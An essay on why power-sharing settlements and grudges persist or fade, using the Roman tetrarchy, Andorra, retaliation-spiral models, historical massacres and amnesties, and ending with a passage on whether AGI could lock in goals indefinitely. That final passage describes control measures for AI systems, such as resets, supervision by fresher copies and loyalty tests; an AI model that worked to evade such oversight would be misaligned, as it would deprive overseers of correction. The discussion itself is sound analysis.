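Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284, after fifty years in which armies had repeatedly proclaimed their own generals emperor. He made Maximian his co-emperor, and in 293 they appointed two junior emperors, Constantius and Galerius, who were to succeed them. Historians call this arrangement the tetrarchy, or rule of four. On 1 May 305, Diocletian and Maximian retired. Constantius and Galerius became the senior emperors as planned, and Severus and Maximinus Daia became the new junior emperors.

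Constantius died in York less than fifteen months later, and his troops proclaimed his son Constantine emperor, although the new line-up had excluded him. Maximian's son Maxentius, who had also been excluded, seized power in Rome that October and brought his father back from retirement. When the surviving emperors met at Carnuntum on the Danube in 308, Diocletian attended but refused to return to power. The civil wars continued, with interruptions, until Constantine defeated his last colleague, Licinius, in 324 and ruled alone.

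The tetrarchy had a plan for succession, but it depended on the emperors agreeing about who should fill each vacancy. Diocletian had enough standing to make his colleagues accept a choice, but nobody had that standing after he retired. Every emperor commanded an army, and soldiers were used to deciding who ruled. Passing over two grown sons of emperors also created two claimants whom the soldiers already knew.

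The bishop of Urgell and the count of Foix had fought over the valleys of Andorra, in the Pyrenees, and in 1278 they settled the dispute by agreeing to rule them jointly. They shared the administration of justice and took turns collecting a yearly tribute. In 1288 a second agreement stopped either of them from building a fortress there without the other's consent. The bishop of Urgell is still one of Andorra's two heads of state. The other is the president of France, because the count's rights passed by inheritance to Henry IV of France, who attached them to the French crown in 1607.

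The bishop's and the count's rights belonged to their offices, and each office already had its own way of finding a successor. The Church appointed a new bishop without needing the count's approval, and the bishop had no say in who inherited Foix. A death therefore never required the two sides to renegotiate who would share power, whereas a death among the Roman emperors did. The agreement also specified rights that a newcomer could look up, such as whose turn it was to collect the tribute. Its limit on fortresses made it harder for either side to prepare a surprise seizure.

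The people who lived under the agreement also helped preserve it. In 1793 the revolutionary government in France rejected the tribute as a feudal relic and gave up its role. The Andorrans asked for the arrangement back, and Napoleon restored it in 1806. The Andorrans had good reason to prefer two distant princes, each of whom limited the other, to a single powerful neighbour. Rome had no comparable group that both benefited from having four emperors and had the power to insist on keeping them.

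Like Andorra, the Gévaudan in southern France had a shared lordship that outlived its makers. The bishop of Mende and Philip IV of France agreed to share authority over it in 1307, and their successors kept the arrangement until the French Revolution abolished it. This supports the idea that attaching rights to offices helps a settlement survive the deaths of individuals, although the settlement can still end if someone abolishes the office.

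But the prizes were so unequal that the comparison with Rome can't show how much of Andorra's stability came from the agreement's design. Constantine eventually won the whole Roman Empire by breaking the tetrarchy's rules. A bishop of Urgell who broke the agreement of 1278 could have gained a few poor mountain valleys, and would have risked war with the count of Foix and, in later centuries, with France.

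## How limited memory can start and end retaliation

A new bishop of Urgell could learn what he had inherited in Andorra by reading the agreement of 1278, but groups in a long feud seldom have a shared account of how it began. Each generation sees what the other side did last and has to guess why. This ignorance can start a retaliation spiral, in which each side answers the other's last hostile act with another, but it can also help to end one.

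### How one mistake becomes a feud

Older theories of retaliatory spirals explain why fear makes two groups fight, but not why most feuds end. The model in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) explains both.

In the model, two groups take turns to act, and each group has a different representative each time. All she knows about the past is how the other group's last act towards hers looked, either good (peaceful) or bad (aggressive). She responds to that act and then makes an opening act of her own, which the other group's next representative will see. Members of a normal group prefer to be peaceful towards peaceful people and aggressive towards aggressive ones. But there is a small chance that the other group is hostile by nature and always attacks.

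People also sometimes mistake a good act for a bad one, though never the reverse. The mistake could come from a misunderstanding, an order that went wrong, or a few extremists who attack in the name of a group that wants peace.

Suppose each group thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile, and people misread 5% of good acts as bad. Group A begins with a good act, but group B's representative sees a bad one. Either A is hostile (10%), or A is normal and B has misread the act (0.9 × 5% = 4.5%). B's representative therefore puts the chance that A is hostile at 10/14.5, or about 69%. He retaliates and, expecting more trouble, also makes a bad opening act. A's next representative doesn't know about the misreading, so she sees an attack and responds in kind. The two groups keep fighting although both would prefer peace.

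### Why a later generation tries a good act

A later representative who sees a bad act has more reason to doubt what it means, because a mistake by either side at any earlier point would have led to it. By period t, the chance that two normal groups have already had at least one misreading is 1 − 0.95ᵗ. The chance that the other group is hostile, given a bad act, is therefore

0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9(1 − 0.95ᵗ)].

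| Period | Chance that two normal groups are already in a spiral | Chance that the other group is hostile, after a bad act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 11 | 43% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 50 | 92% | 11% |

By the fiftieth period, an observer who sees a bad act puts the chance of hostility at 11%, barely above the 10% estimate of someone who has seen nothing. These figures assume that everyone who has seen a bad act so far has responded with another.

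In practice somebody would try a good act sooner. Suppose mutual peace leaves a group 1 better off than mutual fighting, while a good act that meets a bad response leaves it 3 worse off. A good act is then worth trying if the chance of a good response is above three quarters. That chance is 0.95 times the chance that the other group is normal, so the risk that the other group is hostile has to be below about 21%. The risk first falls that low in the eleventh period. The representative in that period still retaliates for the last act she saw, but she opens with a good act. If the other group is normal and reads that act correctly, it knows at once that her group is normal too, because hostile groups never make good acts. The spiral then ends, and peace lasts until the next misreading.

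The result holds even if people have no idea how long the groups have been dealing with each other. In that case, every representative who sees a bad act tries a good one with the same small probability, about 7% in this example. If spirals never ended, everybody would eventually see bad acts, and nobody could tell from them who was hostile. Somebody would then have reason to try a good act.

Making mistakes rarer reduces conflict only modestly. In the example, two normal groups spend about 25% of their time in conflict. If people misread 1% of good acts instead of 5%, the figure falls to about 19%. The drop is small because a bad act becomes stronger evidence of hostility, so the groups wait until the forty-third period to try a good one. As mistakes become extremely rare, the share of time in conflict settles near 18%. It approaches zero only if the initial suspicion of hostility also becomes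 very small.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that it would take serious empirical work to show that real conflicts end this way. One of their own examples suggests that conflicts can end for other reasons. Fighting between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, known as La Violencia, broke out in 1948, and the parties agreed to share power in 1957. Nine years is too short for a new generation to take over, and the leaders who made the agreement, including the hard-line Conservative Laureano Gómez, knew a good deal about how the fighting had begun. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, attributes the agreement partly to horror at the violence and partly to lessons from earlier failed negotiations, both of which depend on people remembering what had happened.

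### What a complete record would change

The spiral in the example continues only because the representatives don't know the full history. *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012), an earlier version of the work, points out that a full record of what each side did, and how the other side saw it, would prevent spirals. In the first misreading, B mistakes A's good act for an attack and retaliates. With such a record, A's next representative can see that B made a mistake. A normal group would have retaliated too, so B's response doesn't change the 10% chance that B is hostile. She therefore makes a good act straight away instead of leaving it to a representative in the eleventh period.

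A long record would also make it harder for a spiral to begin between groups that have been at peace. Only good acts can be misread in this model, so one act that looked good proves the other side is normal. A group that remembers the other side's last three acts would become suspicious only if all three looked bad. If the other side is normal and all three acts were good, the chance that all three looked bad is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

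Complete memory might therefore prevent the spirals of retaliation that limited memory starts and later ends. But this conclusion depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real rivals.

Each side needs the other's records as well as its own, because it has to know how the other saw its actions. A's own archive would show only that A took a good action and B then attacked. A's representative could have worked that out without an archive, since she already knows that her group is normal. She would still put the chance that B is hostile at about 53% and retaliate. Two rivals with perfect but separate records could therefore still blame each other for starting the conflict.

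The argument also assumes that people never mistake a bad act for a good one. If they sometimes do, one good act on record no longer proves that a group isn't hostile, and limited memory may not lead anyone to try a good act on purpose. These mistakes end some spirals, so two normal groups spend less time fighting, and a bad act remains better evidence of hostility than it would without them, however long the groups have been in contact. If that evidence stays strong enough, nobody tries a good act on purpose, and a spiral lasts until somebody mistakes an attack for a friendly gesture.

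The model also treats each group as permanently normal or hostile, so a good act from a century ago is as reassuring as one from last week. Prussia promised in 1728 to respect Maria Theresa's inheritance, but that promise revealed little about Frederick II, who invaded Silesia in 1740.

Hostile groups also never pretend to be friendly in this model. A patient aggressor with a complete record to consider might behave well while weak so that its rival would trust it later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out most such calculations because each representative acts in only one period, and they suggest future research on longer-lived players.

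Spirals still end when memory is long but incomplete. As long as the representatives can see only a fixed number of past acts, however large, there will always be later periods in which a normal group may try a good act even though every act it remembers was bad. This holds even if each group also remembers the exact dates of a fixed number of grievances, such as massacres, however long ago they took place. Better memory can prevent a conflict, but it can also make one permanent. In a model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti that the two economists discuss, information about each group instead builds up without limit, and the groups end in either permanent peace or permanent war.

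### Grudges that end with a leader

*Cycles of Distrust* also considers visibly "crazy" leaders, who attack whether or not their group is hostile. An attack by one of them is not evidence about the group, so the other side's next representative offers peace. If such leaders are common enough, only their arrival ends spirals, because they interrupt so many that an attack by anyone else remains strong evidence of hostility.

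Governments sometimes deliberately blame a leader rather than the country. During the Kosovo war in 1999, President Bill Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia, only with their leadership. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith analyse how leader-specific punishment, which ends when the leader who cheated leaves office, affects cooperation.

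The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. A country that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4. If the partner punishes cheating forever, the cheating country gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later period, so cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the punishment ends when the leader leaves office, the citizens can restore cooperation by removing him. With a discount factor of 0.9, they benefit from doing so if removing him reduces their payoff by less than 9. A leader who expects to be removed compares the gain of 1 from cheating with losing office. If being in office is worth 10 to him in each period, a discount factor of only about 0.09 is enough to deter him.

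This advantage exists only if the citizens of both countries can remove their leaders easily enough. If either leader is secure, cooperation again needs a discount factor of 0.5, and once it breaks down, it does not resume until that leader dies or loses power. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan. The Gulf states cut their economic ties with Jordan after it did not enforce sanctions on Iraq over the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. King Hussein died on 7 February 1999, and within two weeks Jordan's neighbours were offering money and trade to his son Abdullah, although few of Jordan's policies seemed likely to change. The timing suggests that the grudge was against Hussein personally, but the neighbours may also have feared that Jordan's economy would collapse during the succession.

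McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, provide broader evidence from trade figures. They treat an unusually large fall in trade between two countries as a sign of poor relations. A change of leader in an autocracy generally reduces trade, but after such a fall, a new leader tends to restore it. A new autocrat may therefore escape a grudge held against his predecessor, but can also disrupt good relations. Both effects are much smaller in democracies.

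Every leader in the model has the same aims, so a new leader doesn't have to be better than the old one to be trusted. He is trusted only because everyone follows a rule that trust starts again with each new leader. This makes the rule easy to apply, but people have to know about it. A policy essay from the Hoover Institution argues that citizens have less reason to depose a leader if nobody has told them that the punishment would end with him.

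Leader-specific punishment also makes threats more believable. If two countries have threatened to stop cooperating forever, both would gain by dropping the punishment once it has begun, so a leader thinking of cheating may expect them to relent. When the punishment applies only to the leader who cheated, citizens can end it by replacing him, and he still loses his job. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the argument to cases where states observe each other's conduct imperfectly. Even then, leaders whose citizens can easily replace them can commit to deeper cooperation.

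### Forgiving strategies when acts go wrong

Retaliation between the same two parties can also end if one of them lets an offence pass. The benefit is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma where moves sometimes go wrong. Suppose each player gets 6 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other loses 2.

Two players who use tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, do well until one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, the first player then copies that, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern. Each gets an average payoff of 3 a round instead of 6. Players who respond to any defection by defecting forever do even worse, because a single accident permanently ends cooperation.

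One remedy is tit-for-two-tats, in which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. If both players use it, a single accidental defection doesn't start retaliation. Another is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. When two players use this strategy, they both defect once after an accidental defection and then return to cooperation.

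In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how 384 people recruited at Harvard played such games. In most of the games, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing. The researchers also varied how much cooperation was worth.

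In games with errors where cooperation was worth enough for self-interested players to sustain it, players cooperated after their partner's first defection 63–77% of the time, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18–33% of the following rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors. These last two ranges overlap, so the evidence that errors made players slower to retaliate is stronger than the evidence that errors made them quicker to resume cooperating.

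The lenient strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones in these games. Kindness doesn't seem to explain why people chose them. Each player divided money with a stranger at the end of the session, and the researchers concluded that generosity was not a key factor in who cooperated when cooperation paid well.

Unlike the groups in *Cycles of Conflict*, the players knew when they had defected by accident, so they could recognise their partner's retaliation as a response to it. Two governments are unlikely to have such clear information about an incident on their border. The experiment also had modest stakes, with players earning $22 on average, and losing a round did not weaken a player in the next one.

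Others can exploit leniency. Someone who knows that her partner is using tit-for-two-tats can defect every other round without provoking retaliation. She then averages 7 a round, and her partner averages 2. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* identifies a similar weakness in games where players choose how much to cooperate. A generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against players who also use it, but it is always vulnerable to invasion by uncooperative players.

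### Whether longer memory helps

Tit-for-two-tats requires a player to remember at least two rounds. In the experiment, 65% of players used strategies that looked back further than the last round when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none. The extra memory made it easier for these players to forgive, because they needed it to tell an isolated accident from a pattern of cheating.

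Theorists disagree about whether still longer memory helps. Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited Memory Can Be Beneficial for the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulate players who learn from experience how their neighbours in a network behave. Cooperation fails when memory is very short, spreads when memory is a little longer, and declines when it is longer still. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small Groups and Long Memories Promote Cooperation*, find that longer memory makes cooperation easier to evolve, especially in small groups, because more strategies can then protect cooperation from invaders.

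The two results may differ because the players use their memories differently. In the first model, players use the past to predict what others will do, and a long record may lead them to expect behaviour that others have since abandoned. In the second, they can respond to the past in any way, including by ignoring most of it. Neither model shows that remembering more must make a player more or less forgiving.

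### Forgetting, forgiving and doubting old evidence

A rival can stop retaliating because it has forgotten an injury, has forgiven it, or no longer thinks the injury reveals much about the other side. These cases may look the same from outside, but the rival would respond differently to new evidence in each.

Suppose a state's neighbour shelled one of its towns sixty years ago, and the state has long since stopped retaliating. A newly opened archive then proves that the neighbour's president ordered the attack on purpose. If the state had forgotten the attack, the news could revive the grudge. If it had forgiven the attack, the news should change little, because the state already believed the attack was deliberate and had decided to cooperate anyway. If it had made peace because it thought the shelling was probably a mistake, it now has reason to become more suspicious. If it had been punishing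 only that president, it would want to know whether he was still in power.

In *Cycles of Conflict*, the generation that ends the spiral remembers the last attack and retaliates for it in the same period that it tries a good act. It tries the good act because it has worked out that the attack is poor evidence of hostility, not because it has forgiven the other group. A party with complete memory could reason in the same way, and could also forgive, or punish only one leader. It could not forget, although what communities lose by forgetting varies a good deal from one injury to another.

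## Which grudges fade between generations and which last

On 13 December 1943, German troops killed 693 inhabitants of Kalavryta, a town in southern Greece, after resistance fighters had executed 78 German prisoners. Survivors remembered the massacre. A survivor's grandchild born in 1980 knows about it from relatives, and a family that moved to the town in 2000 may know about it only from school, a memorial or the annual commemoration. Kalavryta is officially a "martyr town".

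When the last survivors of a massacre die, their town loses its direct memories of it. Families can go on telling the story, though it may lose detail and emotional force with each retelling. School lessons, memorials and laws last until somebody changes them, regardless of who is still alive.

### Caution that lasts one generation

Floods are useful for measuring how long direct memory affects behaviour, because politicians gain nothing by keeping resentment over a flood alive. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest river or stream than before. In the next 25 years, they returned to about the old height. The researchers conclude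 that caution depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

However, new settlements moved uphill by more in the study's control region than in the region around the Vltava river. This weakens the case that memories of the Vltava's floods caused the move, although the same storms may have flooded other rivers too. Fanta and colleagues also accept that people may have remembered the danger and built near the river anyway, because they needed water every day and an extreme flood came only once in several generations.

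Public attention to songs and biographies also fades in two stages, quickly while people still talk about them and more slowly once people remember them mainly through written records. The first stage lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. But losing interest in a song is very different from giving up a grudge, so grudges may not fade in the same way.

A more direct test would be whether former enemies become less likely to fight again over time. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson collected the kind of data this would need. His *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* covers 779 cases in which a pair of opponents fought and people died. But even if the risk of another war falls over time, grudges may not have faded. Suppose there are 100 pairs of former enemies, half with a constant 10% chance of fighting again each year and half with a constant 1% chance.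 The average risk in the first year is 5.5%. After thirty years, only about two of the more hostile pairs are still at peace, compared with 37 of the others, so the average risk among the pairs still at peace is about 1.5%, even though no pair has become less likely to fight.

### Hatred in German towns

Some hostility lasts far longer than two generations. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and people in many towns murdered the Jews who lived there. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), compared 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the 1920s. Of these, 235 had pogroms during the plague.

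| Measure of antisemitism | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Nazi Party vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 inhabitants | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Towns where attackers damaged or destroyed the synagogue in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |

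The first row depends on only 20 pogroms, one of them in a town without a medieval pogrom. One more in such a town would have cut the ratio from about seven to under four. The overall case is stronger because all five measures point the same way and the differences remain when the researchers compare towns only about 20 miles apart. Medieval pogroms also still predict later antisemitism when the researchers adjust for medieval features such as whether a town had a market or a bishop.

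This was a prejudice built on a false accusation, not a grudge over a real injury, but it shows that hostility can outlive every witness by centuries, even in places where no Jews lived for much of that time. Local customs may have helped preserve it. People in the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on the town's Jews every year until 1968.

Medieval pogroms did not predict later antisemitism in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, and they predicted it much less strongly in cities that grew quickly after 1750. The fast-growing cities grew mainly through migration, while most of the other towns had few newcomers for centuries. Before 1820, migration in Prussia was about 2% per generation. At that rate, assuming 25-year generations, about 68% of a town's people in 1820 would descend from its inhabitants of 1350, compared with about 14% if migration were 10% per generation.

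Between 1350 and 1820, births and deaths replaced the population of these towns about nineteen times. The hostility survived, but large numbers of newcomers, who hadn't grown up with the town's stories and customs, seem to have weakened it. Growing cities also differed from small towns in other ways, but Voigtländer and Voth find that migration explains the weaker link between earlier and later hostility better than industrialisation does.

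Even among towns that had a medieval pogrom, more than nine in ten had none in the 1920s. The old hatred raised the risk of violence, but it took Germany's defeat in the First World War and the unrest that followed to make violence more likely across the country.

### Greek car buyers and the German occupation

The Greek debt crisis shows how a grudge can return after years without visible effect. From 2010, Germany insisted on harsh spending cuts in exchange for helping to rescue Greece from its debts. German newspapers called the Greeks lazy, and Greek demonstrators carried pictures of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, in a Nazi uniform. *Collective Remembrance and Private Choice* (Fouka and Voth, 2022) examines whether the quarrel affected people more in places where German troops had massacred civilians or destroyed towns during the Second World War.

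They identified 400 towns that had suffered such reprisals and compared monthly car registrations across 51 prefectures from 2008 to 2014. Before the crisis, German cars had a higher market share in the prefectures that had suffered reprisals than in the others. At the height of the dispute, that share fell by 4 percentage points in a prefecture with average exposure to reprisals and by 17 points in the most exposed one, relative to prefectures with no exposure. These are large falls from an average share of about 26% before the crisis.

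If poverty had caused the change, sales of other expensive cars should have fallen in the same places, but they didn't. Reprisals by Italian and Bulgarian troops had no such effect. In the elections of 2007 and 2009, parties critical of Germany did no better in areas with German reprisals than elsewhere, but after the crisis began they gained up to 3 percentage points more in those areas.

The next question is what had kept the memory alive. Since the 1990s, towns that suffered reprisals have been able to apply for martyr status, which brings no money but usually leads to more ceremonies and school lessons about the massacres. The expert committee that decides on applications was much more likely to approve a town if records showed that the Germans had destroyed at least half of it. Towns just above that level were no more likely to apply than towns just below it, so chance partly determined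 which towns near the 50% mark received the status.

Fouka and Voth found that German cars lost more of their market share in prefectures with more martyr towns, even among prefectures that had suffered similar numbers of reprisals. Towns with a memorial but no official martyr status showed similar effects. Areas that had suffered reprisals but had neither a memorial nor the status did not vote differently from the rest of Greece after the crisis.

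Family stories seem to have mattered less. In a 2017 survey, residents of martyr towns were less likely than people elsewhere to want a German car and more likely to blame Germany for the crisis. This was true whether their families were local or had come from another town. Memorials and lessons can apparently pass a grudge to people whose relatives did not suffer.

The evidence on memorials is weaker than that on martyr status, because towns that built memorials may already have been more patriotic or resentful. The war had also ended less than seventy years before the crisis, so some witnesses were still alive.

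### A siege revived after three centuries

Politicians in Austria revived a much older conflict, which no living person had witnessed. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna in 1529 and 1683, and their troops looted villages in the surrounding countryside and killed or kidnapped many of the inhabitants. Ochsner and Roesel (2024), in *Activated History*, found that the memory of the attacks had survived in those places, but residents had shown no particular hostility to Muslims until the mid-2000s.

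In 2002 a Catholic bishop, Kurt Krenn, claimed that Austria faced a third Turkish siege, this time from within, according to Eurozine's *Vienna has fallen*. The far-right Freedom Party adopted the idea in 2005 under its new leader, Heinz-Christian Strache, with the slogan "Vienna must not become Istanbul". Villagers already knew the story of the sieges from folklore and school, and the campaign connected it with present-day Turkish and Muslim immigrants, who had nothing to do with the sieges. Far-right voting and anti-Muslim feeling then rose more in places that Ottoman troops had pillaged than elsewhere.

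Ochsner explained in the American Economic Association's *The political power of historical narratives* (2024) that the Ottomans' auxiliary troops were especially brutal but couldn't cross the Danube, which had almost no bridges or ferries at the time. Which side of the river a village was on therefore helps predict whether the troops pillaged it, and the researchers could use this to separate the effect of the attacks from other differences between villages.

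He estimated that one in seven voters in pillaged places supported the party only because its campaign echoed local history. He presumably meant one in seven of the party's own voters, since the party won only 14.8% of the vote in Vienna in 2005. The number of Muslims living in the pillaged places also fell after the campaign.

In other countries, too, the effect of old violence seems to depend on whether anyone has organised around it. Villamil (2021) examined 2,100 Spanish municipalities and found that the long-term political effects of Francoist killings depended on whether clandestine left-wing networks had kept the memory alive during the dictatorship. *Collective Memories of Violence and Political Attitudes* looks at central Italy, where French colonial troops attacked civilians in 1944 and the state left the attacks out of its official account of the war. It argues that memories of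 such violence have no political effect until a change in politics makes them relevant.

A long period of calm is weak evidence that a grudge has gone. In 2004, Austrian villages that the Ottomans had attacked showed no difference in hostility to Muslims from villages they hadn't attacked. In *Cycles of Conflict*, limited memory ends a spiral of conflict because later generations can't tell what an old attack meant, but a school or a party can give them a simple explanation.

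### Forgetting what war costs

The death of a generation can also make war more likely if its members knew how terrible the last war was. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that people who had lived through a great war would avoid another for the rest of their lives, while their grandchildren, who knew it only from books, would be more willing to fight. The flood study gives some support by analogy, since people seem to have stayed cautious for about a generation and then returned to the river.

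Richardson's model of an arms race shows why fading grudges and fading caution can work against each other. As American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* explains, the race is stable only if the "fatigue and expense" of preparing for war outweighs the threat each side sees. Suppose two identical rivals each adjust their arms every year by

k × (the rival's arms) − a × (their own arms) + g,

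where k measures how strongly they react to each other, a is their reluctance to bear the burden, and g is a lasting grievance. If a is greater than k, both end up with arms of g/(a − k). With k at 0.2, a at 0.3 and g at 1, that is 10. Now suppose a new generation cares half as much about the old grievance but is also less afraid of war, so that g falls to 0.5 and a to 0.22. Each side's arms rise to 25, although the grudge has halved. If a falls below 0.2, the arms race never levels off.

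In Richardson's model, the coefficient *a* represents the present burden of arms, so using it for memories of war goes beyond what the model describes. The example shows only that a rivalry doesn't necessarily become safer when the grudge weakens.

The historical evidence for Toynbee's idea is weak. If it were right, we might expect great wars to come in waves a couple of generations apart, but records of violent conflict over about 600 years show no regular cycle after adjusting for world population growth. Richardson also found that wars broke out about as irregularly as unrelated accidents. This is good evidence against a single worldwide cycle, but countries fight their worst wars at different times, so separate national cycles could still cancel out in the worldwide totals.

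Experience of war doesn't reliably make people cautious either. The Second World War began in Europe only 21 years after the First ended, when tens of millions of people still remembered it. Édouard Daladier, the French prime minister, had fought in the trenches, and in 1938 he agreed to give Hitler part of Czechoslovakia to avoid another war. Hitler had also fought in the trenches, but he wanted to reverse the result. The deaths of people who remember a war could therefore remove either a fear of repeating it or a desire for revenge.

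### Amnesties between living enemies

Some enemies have agreed to stop acting on past wrongs while most of the people involved were still alive. Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC and helped a group of oligarchs, the Thirty, take power there. According to ancient sources, the Thirty killed about 1,500 people before exiled democrats fought their way back. In 403, the two sides made peace with the help of a Spartan king, Pausanias, and the Athenians swore not to "recall wrongs" against one another.

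The oath didn't cover the Thirty, the Eleven who had carried out their executions, or the Ten who had governed the port of Piraeus for them. Even these men could return to ordinary life if they submitted to a public examination of their conduct. Anyone who had killed with his own hands could still face a murder charge. The Athenians placed the main blame on a few dozen leaders, so most of the regime's supporters were safe. In this respect the amnesty resembled leader-specific punishment.

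In practice, the amnesty mainly stopped people from prosecuting one another for what they had done under the Thirty. Speakers in court still brought up how their opponents had behaved under the regime. Because the amnesty restricted what people did about the past rather than what they knew, even a party with complete memory could follow it. The democrats enforced it harshly. When one man began to stir up old grievances, the politician Archinus persuaded the council to execute him without trial.

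The peace had one serious breach. Many oligarchs had moved to Eleusis, a town near Athens that the settlement allowed them to govern. In 401, the Athenians heard that the oligarchs were hiring mercenaries and marched against them. They killed the oligarchs' generals at a meeting to discuss terms, then swore a new oath of reconciliation with the rest. Athens had no further civil war of this kind, and its democracy lasted until Macedon curtailed it in 322, 81 years after the first oath.

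The French king Henry IV tried something similar in the Edict of Nantes, which he issued in April 1598 after 36 years of intermittent war between Catholics and Protestants. He ordered that the memory of everything both sides had done should be "extinguished", as if it had never happened. He forbade prosecutors to bring cases about it and his subjects to insult or provoke each other over it. The exceptions included rape, arson and treacherous murder committed for private revenge and outside the fighting.

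Such an order was not enough by itself. A royal edict in 1570 had also told the French to forget their civil war, and two years later Catholics killed thousands of Protestants in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. In 1598, Henry gave the Protestants stronger protection, including special courts with judges of both faiths and the right to keep garrisons in dozens of towns. After a Catholic assassin killed him in 1610, the regent, Marie de' Medici, confirmed the 1598 edict within weeks.

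Protestants and the crown fought again in the 1620s, and in 1629 Louis XIII took away the Protestants' fortified towns but left them their right to worship. His son, Louis XIV, revoked the Edict of Nantes in October 1685, 87 years after Henry IV issued it. Almost nobody alive by then could remember the original wars, and forgetting how destructive they were may have contributed to the edict's failure. But the Protestants had also been without their fortresses for more than half a century, so Louis could expect much less resistance than Henry would have faced.

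## Whether AI agents would be long-lived, stable in their goals and complete in memory

If an AI agent had negotiated the Edict of Nantes in 1598, the agent might still have been in place, with the same aims and a full record of the fighting, when Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685. Some researchers think advanced AI could make such an agent possible. Today's agents are far from this, partly for technical reasons and partly because of how companies choose to run them.

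### The case that AI could preserve goals indefinitely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

They count ageing and death among the reasons governments have not lasted, though they are unsure how much these matter. When an authoritarian leader dies, the next one may see things differently, and in a democracy each generation of voters brings its own views. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power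 only four years longer, presumably because most would still lose power in other ways. An AGI would not age, and no single accident or assassin could destroy it if copies existed in many places.

Copies also protect the goals from corruption. Suppose a computer stores a goal as a long string of ones and zeros, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. If the computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of losing any given digit falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Copying protects the goal this well only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to store them in different places.

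An exact copy of a text can still leave its meaning in doubt. The Andorran agreement of 1278 doesn't settle questions that its drafters never considered. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore propose storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning what the founders meant. When a new kind of case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind and ask it to judge.

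Changes that come from learning are harder to prevent, because error correction doesn't stop them. An AI that acts in the world has to take in new facts and adjust its habits. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, these adjustments may change its goals too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could often reset them to a tested state, have less experienced systems supervise them, and keep testing whether they are still loyal. For an important decision, it could brief many fresh copies of the original system, giving each the arguments in a different order, and check whether they agree.

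A majority vote among copies of an agent corrects drift only when the drift is random. If every copy learns the same misleading fact, they may all shift the same way, in which case the vote would confirm the error. A less-informed version of the agent could catch the error, but it might also object to a sensible response to changed circumstances. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that caused such shifts, or even halt technological and social change.

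Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, makes a similar case about digital people, meaning human-like minds that run on computers. Rulers have always had to hand power to children or allies, and he thinks a lot changes in each handover. Digital rulers need not die, and their society might never replace one generation with another. Somebody could also program a virtual world to reset whenever an important feature changed. But he doubts that technology would remove competition between societies, because an enemy could still attack a government that had complete control at home, though competition might end if, for example, one society gained an overwhelming lead. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in this reasoning.

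His exception for competition matters here because settlements exist only between rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* bases its claim about millions of years on the assumption that one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Two AI powers that had settled a dispute would not have such dominance, since each could still disrupt the other. The arguments about storage and drift would apply to them, but they would have no assurance that nobody could interfere.

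Finnveden and his co-authors also assume that people will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. They expect the problem to be easier in this case, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods. They claim only that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely or would arrive with the first AGI, and they accept that they can't rule out every source of drift.

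### How long present models last

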